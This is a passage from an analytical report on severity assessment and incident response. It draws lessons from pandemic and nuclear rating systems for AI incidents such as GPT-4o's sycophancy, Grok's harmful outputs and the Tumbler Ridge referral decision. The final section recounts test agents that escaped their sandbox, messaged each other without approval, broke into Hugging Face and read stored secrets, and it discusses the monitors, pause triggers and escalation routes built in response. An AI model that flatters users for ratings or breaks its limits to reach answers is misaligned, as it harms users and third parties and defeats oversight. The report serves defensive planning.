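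An alert set at the 90th percentile will occur in about one week in ten even if nothing has changed, so it marks an unusual week but not necessarily a harmful one. The impact alert uses values fixed in advance, which the two Singaporean officials tested for false alarms and missed epidemics.

There is little published evidence on how these tools fared in COVID-19. One documented case is Ireland, which had no national system for assessing a pandemic's severity. *Establishing a COVID‐19 pandemic severity assessment surveillance system in Ireland* describes how Irish researchers adapted the WHO method to the new virus after WHO declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The three ratings suited COVID-19 even though they were not designed for it, but the researchers were still building the system during the weeks when officials most needed an early rating. Singapore's percentiles would not have been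 ready either, because they describe influenza, and a new coronavirus has no data from the previous two years.

### Fukushima's rating rose from 4 to 7

Countries rate nuclear accidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs up to Level 7. An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, and Japan's nuclear regulator revised the accident's rating twice in the following month.

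| Date | Provisional rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Level 4 | Early information about reactor 1 |
| 18 March | Level 5 | Damaged cores, lost cooling and abnormal radiation at the edge of the site |
| 12 April | Level 7 | Estimates of the total radioactive release |

*Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (Dalton, 2011) gives the evidence for the Level 5 rating. According to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7*, the regulator had rated reactors 1, 2 and 3 separately at Level 5, but treated them as a single event when it raised the rating to Level 7. AI responders also have to decide whether to treat several faults with one cause as one incident.

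Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributes the final rise in the Fukushima accident's severity rating to new data on the radiation already released. The plant's condition did not prompt the rise. On the same day, the International Atomic Energy Agency (2011) called the situation very serious but saw early signs of recovery in the plant's electrical power and instruments. People who saw the rating jump two levels could easily have thought the accident was getting worse.

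*INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, gives two independent estimates of the release. The nuclear regulator, which was part of METI, analysed the reactors and estimated 370,000 terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. The Nuclear Safety Commission worked backwards from radiation readings in the environment and estimated 630,000. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands, so the 1.7-fold difference did not affect the rating. Chernobyl, also Level 7, released about 5.2 million.

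These totals combine two substances. According to METI's figures, the scale counts each unit of caesium-137, which stays in the soil for decades, as 40 units of iodine-131, which mostly decays within weeks. The AI severity scale in the stress test by Gomez and colleagues had no comparable rule for adding several moderate harms together. Physicists can calculate the conversion rate for radiation, but there is no way to calculate how many leaked addresses equal one case of bad medical advice, so an AI company would have to choose its own rate and admit that it is a value judgement.

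Even Level 7 was provisional. METI said an expert committee would determine the official rating after investigators had found the causes and confirmed measures to prevent a repeat.

The month of low ratings did less harm than it might have, because Japan did not wait for a higher rating before evacuating people. By the evening of 12 March, when the rating was 4, the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave.

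### Triggers that need no estimate of harm

American nuclear plants follow preset rules for acting before anyone can estimate the harm from an accident. An *emergency action level* is a preset reading or condition, such as the loss of all normal and backup AC power for 15 minutes, that puts the plant into one of four emergency classes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after their instruments show that the plant has reached one of these levels. Operators have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities.

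Many of these levels depend on three barriers that keep radioactive material in: the metal casing around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. Under the industry's usual scheme, the plant enters the highest class, a general emergency, when it has lost two barriers and has lost or may lose the third. The operator then recommends evacuation or shelter for people nearby. Neither step requires an estimate of how much radiation has escaped or how many people it might hurt.

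An AI laboratory could count the barriers around an agent, such as the limits on which systems it can reach, the monitor that records what it does, and the staff's ability to shut it down. If the agent had got past two of these and staff doubted the third, the plan would require the strongest response. An engineer on a night shift could check all three in minutes. However, a company with only this kind of trigger would miss serious incidents that break through no barrier, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice.

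The International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks, have a comparable list. A country must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype, within 24 hours of assessing it. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
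3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The International Health Regulations require a country to notify WHO of an event if the answer to at least two of four questions about it is yes. An unusual event with a significant risk of spreading across borders already meets two of these criteria, so a country may have to report it before knowing whether the disease is serious. WHO's review committee found this method more flexible and useful than the list of notifiable diseases it replaced.

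The short list still works because each disease on it is rare and a laboratory test can confirm it. Some AI rules also have triggers that apply before harm occurs, and stolen model weights would suit such a list. An entry like "the model deceived its developer" would suit it less well, because no test can confirm it and two careful investigators could disagree for weeks.

### Plans that mainly reassure

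The sociologist Lee Clarke doubts that many disaster plans are meant to work. In an interview published by the University of Chicago Press, he recalls visiting the library in Valdez, the Alaskan town at the end of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, and finding a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He came to call such plans "fantasy documents".

In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke argues that organisations running dangerous operations need the public to believe they could handle a catastrophe, so they write plans that promise more than anyone could deliver. He concludes that these plans have no chance of success but serve as symbols of control and order. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, lists nuclear power, oil transport and toxic waste among the industries that plan in this way. On Clarke's view, the danger is that such plans persuade people to accept risks they would otherwise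 have refused.

The pandemic reviews contain evidence for Clarke's argument. Of the 128 countries (out of 194) that answered a WHO survey, 58% said they had a national plan for building the capacities that the health regulations require, and as few as 10% said they had fully built them. Hine warned that Britain's framework should not imply that the government could cope with many thousands more deaths than it was equipped for.

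Hine's review of Britain's response to the 2009 influenza pandemic found that planning had helped even though Britain had planned for a different virus, because officials had already made many decisions in principle and the people involved had worked together before. WHO had a stockpile of antiviral drugs and a list of poorer countries to receive them, and it delivered the first three million courses within about a month. Vaccine donations had fewer advance arrangements and ran into disputes over liability, legal agreements and national licensing. The comparison is imperfect because the vaccine did not yet exist in April 2009, but the committee that reviewed WHO's response thought more preparation would have reduced some of the delays.

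This reply applies only to the parts of the plans that the pandemic tested. H1N1 was mild, and Hine says that several parts of the British framework, including the handling of large numbers of bodies, went largely untested. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that reports written after disasters are often fantasy documents too, produced to prove that somebody has done something. Governments commissioned Hine's review, and WHO convened its own review committee. Both reviews criticised their sponsors, which makes them more credible, but a sponsor would also hope for the verdict "proportionate and effective".

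A plan writer can answer Clarke by recording, next to each promised step, when somebody last carried it out and how long it took. Outsiders have no such record for most AI companies.

### Which lessons suit AI incidents

Uncounted mild cases can also inflate early severity estimates for AI incidents. If 10 of the first 50 complaints about a chatbot involve a serious loss, the true share among affected customers may be far below 20%, because customers with small problems seldom write in. An AI company can correct its estimate much faster than a health ministry can with a blood survey. If the company keeps logs, staff could read a random sample of conversations the same day.

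The direction of the error is less predictable for AI incidents, however. Presanis and colleagues could treat the simple ratio of deaths to cases as an upper limit because they assumed that doctors are at least as likely to notice severe influenza as mild influenza. With AI, severe cases may be harder to notice than mild ones. A patient who follows fluent but wrong advice may never connect her illness with the chatbot, whereas a customer who misses a refund complains. People responding to AI incidents therefore shouldn't assume that their first estimate is too high, as it was in 2009.

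Influenza also returns every year, so officials can practise rating its severity. AI companies could practise on their many small incidents by rating each one on the first day and again a month later, then comparing the two ratings. But a company may replace its model several times a year, and an old model's failure rates are a weak baseline for a new one.

Nuclear engineers understand the hazard well enough to say in advance that a reactor without cooling will overheat, and roughly how soon. Nobody yet knows which readings come before serious harm from an AI agent, and practice will not provide that knowledge. Early action levels for AI will therefore be guesses, and companies should expect to change them after each incident.

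Pandemic response and nuclear safety both have an authority outside the organisation at fault. WHO cannot punish a country that ignores the health regulations, and Japan's nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until the government replaced it in 2012. Even so, the regulator published each new rating of the Fukushima accident with a date and a reason, so the plant's owner could not keep a low first estimate in place. Most AI companies rate their own incidents and can revise a rating without telling anyone. They could follow the nuclear practice without a new law by publishing the first rating of each serious incident, every later change, and the evidence for each change.

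## Incidents in released AI products, 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, AI companies have published accounts of several incidents in their products, some voluntarily and some after journalists or regulators had exposed the facts. Five of these incidents are documented well enough to reconstruct what staff first noticed, how serious they thought it was and how long they took to stop it. In four of them, the company mentions no written response plan. In the fifth, OpenAI's staff applied a threshold the company had set in advance, and so did not call the police about a user who later killed eight people.

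### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

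Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody raised sycophancy by name. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. The safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and sycophancy can cause harm without one. OpenAI released the new version because the other tests looked good and the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company later called that decision "the wrong call".

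The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the trial was not independent of the training. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and OpenAI uses the same ratings to judge its trials. People often like being agreed with, so flattery would improve a model's results in the trial.

OpenAI staff monitored the new version of ChatGPT for two days. By Sunday they had concluded that it wasn't behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. By then many users had reported that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains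 what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI could probably have started the rollback on Saturday. The old version was available and familiar, so users would have lost little more than a few days of improved memory and fresher information. Many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, so even a modest chance of harm would have justified a rollback. The strength of the evidence on Saturday is not public, but because a rollback takes a day, every hour of hesitation lengthens an already long delay.

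Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to announce small updates. These changes all concern releases, and the company did not announce a trigger for withdrawing a model already in use.

### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

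According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three separate faults caused its Claude models to give some users worse answers than usual in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations | 5 August | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September, and complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
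| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| A change to how Claude picks each word exposed a hidden bug in other software | 25 or 26 August | The model sometimes lost its most probable next word, mainly in Haiku 3.5 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault initially sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Users began complaining in early August, but staff found it hard to tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply that day, but staff did not at first connect them to the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Anthropic had opened an investigation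 in late August, when the complaints had become too frequent and persistent to dismiss.

Several things slowed the diagnosis. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic's tests missed the damage. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. The third fault's symptoms also changed with unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools on, and the same prompt could work once and then fail. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't get the examples they needed.

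One of the fixes made matters worse by exposing the third fault. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it had also been hiding this fault. They removed it in August because they believed they had solved the underlying cause of the related problem.

Anthropic's engineers suspected that the third fault also affected Sonnet 4, but they couldn't reproduce it there after a long investigation. Near the end, they rolled the change back anyway. This was a good decision because the old code was at worst slightly slower, so there was little reason to wait for proof.

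### Two incidents with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly answers posts on the social network X. On the night of 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that supplies Grok's instructions. According to an apology xAI posted a few days later, the change accidentally restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok answered extremist posts in the same tone, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. Staff deleted posts and switched off Grok's text replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change.

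This was the fastest containment of the five, but it could have been faster. In May, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI promised a 24-hour monitoring team. The July change went live at about 11 pm in California, and by xAI's account nobody noticed anything wrong until morning. Either the team missed bad replies overnight, or users prompted few of them before morning. xAI published its list of emergency steps, which includes a complete shutdown, a month later.

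The second incident took much longer. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photographs that other people had posted. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some did the same with pictures of children. X at first treated this as user misconduct and warned that it would punish anyone who made illegal content with Grok.

Around 9 January 2026, X limited image requests to Grok on its network to paying subscribers, but anyone could still edit images for free in Grok's separate app. The British government objected that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Over the next few days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation. On about 14 January, about three weeks after the editing feature appeared, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures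 of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. In the stress test by Gomez and colleagues, the case escalated only because the harm crossed borders.

### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that appears in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026). The company referred users to the police only if there was an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). OpenAI decided that the case did not meet this threshold and closed the account without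 contacting the police.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a teaching assistant at the local secondary school, and herself. She had kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban missed her, and the company found the second account only after her name became public.

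On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user might qualify without mentioning a target, a method or a time. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had closed in June. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for doing this, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. The premier of British Columbia called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reported.

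According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria several months before her letter, which was also before the shooting. She does not mention any review of cases closed under the old criteria. If OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it had closed for violence whenever it loosened the criteria, it might have referred this one in time. A company should do such a review every time it lowers a trigger. The work is limited, because the old cases are in one place and staff have already read them.

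People still disagree about who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 lawsuits by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department was involved, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. In November, Brian Fishman of OpenAI told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts in the legal team make such judgements, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*.

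If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's main failure was letting people with no training in threat assessment overrule those who had it. If Kwon is right, the problem was the criteria, which the company has since changed.

### The five incidents side by side

| Incident | First signal | First judgement | First action | Revision | Time to containment | Sign of a written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
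| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers' unease before release | Good enough to release | Changed the system prompt | Full rollback from the next day | About 5 days from the start of the release | None |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Offensive replies on the morning of 8 July | Not published | Deleted posts | Switched off text replies | About 16 hours | None |
| Claude's quality bugs, August and September 2025 | Users' complaints in early August | Normal variation in feedback | Investigation in late August | From 0.8% of requests to 16% in the worst hour | 30 days until the first fix for the oldest fault, 42 until it was complete on Anthropic's own platform | None |
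| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | Complaints about altered photographs | Misconduct by users | Warned users | Limited to subscribers, then blocked for everyone | About 3 weeks | None |
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 to February 2026 | Automated flag | Below the threshold for calling the police | Closed the account | After the shooting, OpenAI said it would now refer the account | Never, because she opened a second account | A threshold for police referrals |

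Three of the first judgements underestimated the severity, and a fourth allowed the release of a faulty GPT-4o model. None of the five companies' accounts describes a first estimate that was too high. Developers may usually underestimate their incidents, but false alarms rarely lead to a public apology, so these accounts would show the same pattern even if staff overestimated severity just as often.

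### Complaints that staff discounted

People noticed the GPT-4o and Claude problems before any automated measure detected them. But a company with millions of users gets complaints every day, even when nothing is wrong, so "listen to users" is too vague a trigger for a response plan.

A more practical approach is to weigh complaints by how specific they are. A few more complaints than usual that Claude seems less clever are weak evidence of a fault, because people write that every week. Three reports of Thai characters in the middle of an English answer are strong evidence, because a healthy system almost never produces them. In the cost-loss model, the reports of Thai characters have a far higher likelihood ratio. A plan could therefore set a very low trigger for symptoms that should never occur and a trigger based on volume for vague complaints.

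Anthropic promised in September 2025 to develop better tools for following up users' reports. Seven months later it published another account of faults. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that two months of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had turned out to rest on real problems. The models were fine this time, but the software around them had three separate faults. One made Claude clear its earlier reasoning at every turn of some sessions, so it seemed forgetful. The episode suggests that Anthropic still finds it hard to tell real complaints from background noise, despite its promise. It doesn't prove that the company ignored complaints again, because it is unclear how soon staff took them seriously.

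The Grok images mostly harmed people who were not using the tool. A man who asks Grok to undress a colleague in a photo may be satisfied with the result. If X had judged the feature by how often people used it, the most harmful days would have looked like a success. A company should therefore give people who are not its customers a way to complain, and count their complaints separately.

### Averages that hid the worst cases

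On 9 September 2025, five days after the first fix, Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) still described the routing fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with the impact growing from 29 August. That may well be accurate for the whole month, but the fuller account puts the share at 16% in the worst hour, and about 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

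A hypothetical example shows how a fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. Suppose 1,000 people each send 45 messages and the fault affects 0.8% of messages, producing 360 bad answers. If these fall at random, they reach about 300 people, most of whom see only one. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a person whose request went to the wrong server was likely to return there with the next one. In the most extreme case, eight people would get all 360 bad answers and no good ones. The error rate is 0.8% in both cases, but the first is a minor annoyance for many people, while the second leaves a few people with a product that doesn't work.

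An engineer who rates severity from the average alone can't tell these cases apart. She should also look at the share of users affected at least once, the number affected repeatedly and the worst hour so far, all of which come from the same logs.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Those images were the most serious but made up under 1% of the total, so a severity rating based on the typical image would not reflect them. A response plan should therefore rate the worst category separately and base the response on that rating.

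### Partial steps and full ones

OpenAI's change to the system prompt was a partial step that worked as it should. Staff made it within hours of deciding that something was wrong, it reduced the harm, and the rollback began the next day. Limiting Grok's image tool to subscribers did much less. Fewer people could make the images, but subscribers still could for about five more days, until X blocked the images for everyone. Outsiders cannot know whether the first step caused that delay, but it let X announce a response while the harm continued.

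A plan can prevent a partial step from becoming the whole response by requiring whoever takes it to set a time for deciding on the full response. Asking what the step will stop also helps. The prompt change targeted the fault, while the subscription rule limited who could use the feature.

Closing Van Rootselaar's account was also a partial step, though OpenAI treated it as the end of the matter. She could no longer use that account to break the company's rules, but the risk to other people remained, and OpenAI had given up its best way of seeing whether that risk was growing. Leaving a potentially violent user on the service to watch her would be hard to defend. But a company that bans someone for planning violence can no longer monitor a possible danger, which is a reason to tell somebody else about it.

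Castanet reported that police had already visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns. An officer who saw OpenAI's flag alongside those records might have judged the danger differently than OpenAI or the police did separately. Sharing the flag might also have changed nothing, since the police already knew of her and the attack still happened.

### A threshold of imminent harm

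OpenAI's reviewers may have applied their threshold correctly. It required a threat to be both credible and imminent. The attack came about eight months after the flag, so on any ordinary reading it was not imminent in June. A person who may attack within a year does not meet that threshold, however credible the threat is.

The cost-loss rule has no such second test, though how soon the harm may come affects which response makes sense. If an attack may be hours away, someone has to call the emergency services, but if it may be months away, there is time for a slower and gentler response, such as passing the case to an officer who can check it against other records. A plan with only the emergency response will do nothing in the second case.

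OpenAI explains its threshold by saying that too many referrals also do harm. It said that enforcement can distress young people and their families, for example if police arrive unannounced, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). O'Leary added that the company must protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who do nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, notes that people write about violence for many innocent reasons, such as fiction, history or fear after reading the news. YouTube has made a similar argument. Its head of UK public policy told the Southport inquiry that police would be "inundated" if the company reported every piece of hate speech it removed, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. But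 hateful comments are far more common than accounts that staff have reviewed and closed over violence, so YouTube's example has little bearing on OpenAI's case.

How much harm these referrals do depends largely on how the police respond. Suppose one in 500 people whom reviewers flag would go on to attack someone, and a police visit would prevent half of those attacks. Preventing one attack would then take 1,000 visits, 998 of them to people who would never have attacked anyone. Many people would accept that if the police only talked to the people they visited, but far fewer would if the police arrested them. In a Brazilian case that OpenAI cites as a success, the police held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son and attack officers, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues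 that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, OpenAI could easily fix the problem, which matters because reading only one side of a conversation can make a fantasy look like a plan, or a plan look like a fantasy.

The lower threshold has not produced a large number of referrals so far. OpenAI made just over 200 worldwide between July and September 2026, a little more than two a day. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of arrests, charges or mistakes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is now too low or too high. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Data on successful referrals alone would not show how many false alarms or missed cases there were, so two other figures would be especially useful: the share of referrals that police found to be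 groundless, and the number of users whom staff reviewed, did not refer and later learned had been violent.

### What the companies' accounts leave out

Most of the evidence above comes from the companies that had the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish detailed accounts of the GPT-4o update and the Claude bugs, and Anthropic noted that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. The reporting laws that have since taken effect would probably not have required either account. Both companies wrote after they knew the cause, which makes the early signals look clearer than they were at the time.

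The Tumbler Ridge record is much more contested. OpenAI disclosed the closed account after the Wall Street Journal reported on it. When British Columbia sued the company in September 2026, the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI then asked a Californian court to keep the conversations sealed. On 3 December the judge ordered their release, with narrow exceptions such as advice on making weapons (CityNews, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*). Readers will soon be able to judge whether the threat looked credible in June 2025, but establishing who inside OpenAI made the decision would take internal messages or testimony.

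The lack of any mention of a written plan in the other four cases is weak evidence that none existed. OpenAI took about a day to replace a model that served hundreds of millions of people, and its engineers probably had written instructions for this. The company would have had no particular reason to mention them in a public blog post.

Incidents that staff contained quickly are also missing from the public record. If staff following a good plan stopped 95 of a company's 100 incidents within an hour, outsiders would hear about some of the other five and might conclude that the plan was useless. The public record therefore can't show how often response plans succeed. A company could fill part of the gap by publishing a yearly count of its incidents, with how long each took to contain and whether staff used a plan, even if it described none of them in detail.

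All five incidents also come from companies that build their own models. A business that only uses someone else's model would have seen less of the problem. During the routing fault, misrouted requests on Amazon's cloud service, through which many businesses use Claude, peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic, compared with 16% on Anthropic's own platform. A retailer whose chatbot ran on Amazon's service could have seen a few odd answers, found nothing wrong with its own instructions, and learned the cause only when Anthropic published it.

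## Incidents with AI agents inside laboratories, 2026

Users, journalists and victims could see at least some of the harm from released chatbots and image tools. An AI agent that a laboratory is still testing has no customers to complain, so the developer depends on its own monitors and on the organisations the agent disturbs to notice problems. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic found that agents under test had acted on other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI's account is especially useful for judging response plans because it includes decisions that turned out badly.

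### OpenAI's decisions in June and July

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hard cybersecurity test got past the limits on their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. Most of the sequence below comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about odd network activity came from agents taking the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
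| 5 July | An internal service had crashed, and it showed signs of unauthorised administrator access | Took the service offline, saved its data, cancelled the agents' credentials and began a rebuild |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service no longer had the known security hole | Restarted the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion the day before | Asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
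| 19 July | A new alert led back to the same test | Began stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | Published a first account |

The on-call staff on 27 June knew that the alert was real, which test had caused it, and that the agents were passing messages to one another, which nobody had set them up to do. OpenAI doesn't say why they let the test continue. Perhaps a hacking test produces so many odd events that one more seemed normal. But unapproved messages between agents, like Thai characters in Claude's English answers, should never occur, so the threshold for responding to them should be very low.

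The cost-loss rule also favoured stopping. If, for example, a day's halt costs $50,000 in idle computers and staff time and would prevent a break-in costing $10 million, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. The true figures are private, but OpenAI could evidently afford a halt, since it stopped the tests for about two days the following week.

However, stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. If staff had closed the hole they could see and started again, the agents might have looked for another way out, as they did after staff restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, the agents had internet access again. The restart therefore probably mattered more than the decision on 27 June.

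The response of 5 to 7 July would have been a good one to an ordinary intruder. Staff took the service offline the same day, kept the evidence and told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July. A human intruder who loses access has to decide whether to come back, but OpenAI's agents came back because the company gave them the same test again. OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of computing time will keep trying things. Replaying the agents' recorded steps before a restart, as the US agencies now recommend, would have confirmed that the fix worked but could still have missed the new route.

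According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and the staff who investigated the June alert had also seen the messages. The leaders responsible for the response to the July compromise did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. One of the eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested is whether an incident shares a cause with recent ones, but responders can judge this only if somebody recorded the earlier events where responders can find them. If the leaders had seen the observations from May, June and July together, they could have recognized one continuing problem. This is easier to say in hindsight, and nobody has published how many other oddities the same teams noted in those weeks.

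### From Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI had dealt with a takeover of one of its internal services less than two weeks earlier, but it doesn't say whether anyone asked if its own agents could be the intruder. The break-in at Hugging Face was over by 17 July, but OpenAI's agents were working their way into OpenAI's own networks from 13 to 19 July, so a check on 17 July could still have prevented some harm. Every laboratory that runs agents could plan to search its own logs whenever another organisation reports an AI intrusion.

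The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Staff did not yet suspect a connection with Hugging Face, so they assessed the alert as an internal matter.

Stopping the models took longer than stopping the test. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the activity, and on 25 July they ended all training and use of the main model. On 28 July OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated that model. The next day, staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. A containment decision tree of the kind Saul recommends would need to list every copy of a model as well as every system the model can reach.

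OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages. Its first account, published a day after staff found the link, presented the findings as preliminary (OpenAI, 2026). An update a week later added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Only the full report, published 36 days after the first account, included the June alert and the early July compromise. OpenAI may not have connected these events to the break-in by 21 July, but readers of the first account would have thought the story began with the break-in.

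In August OpenAI also said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), it cited both the Hugging Face incident and a separate model, Astra, which had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. Staff therefore followed, at least in part, a pre-written trigger based on a model's abilities, and lost a lot of research time as a result. In June, when the evidence was an odd event during a test, they left the decision to whoever was on call.

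### Changes to the response plan

OpenAI is adding a protocol for misalignment to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan because, it says, agents can misbehave in new ways that don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Each part of the protocol addresses a weakness in the earlier response.

| Addition to the plan | When it could have helped |
|---|---|
| Triggers and set responses by severity, for behaviour such as trying to get round limits or cooperating with other agents without approval | 27 June, when on-call staff had to judge the behaviour themselves |
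| An escalation route for monitors' alerts and for employees' own observations | Late May, when one team's observations did not reach the response leaders |
| A list of the teams that must join a response | 5 July, when the response dealt with the security hole and not with the agents' behaviour |
| Decision rights for pausing work, containing it, notifying outsiders and approving a restart | 7 July, when the tests began again |

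The right to approve a restart may be the most valuable of these, because many plans specify who can stop a system but not who can restart it. OpenAI also wants thresholds for misbehaviour during training, with three responses: contain it at once, correct it during the training run, or fix it before the next one. This would let staff act on a worrying but slow-moving problem without treating it as an emergency.

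OpenAI described most of this in the future tense, and it has not published the triggers or the names of the roles. Its technical report and the accompanying blog post, released the same day, differ on how far the old process failed. The report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

One new rule was already in force in August. Software monitors read the models' actions and their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If staff have not shown the alert to be false within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity.

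Under the new rule, staff must pause a test once they establish that the agents' behaviour is real, which is easier than judging how serious it is. On 27 June, staff had already established this but underestimated the severity, so the rule would have required them to pause the test without estimating severity. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

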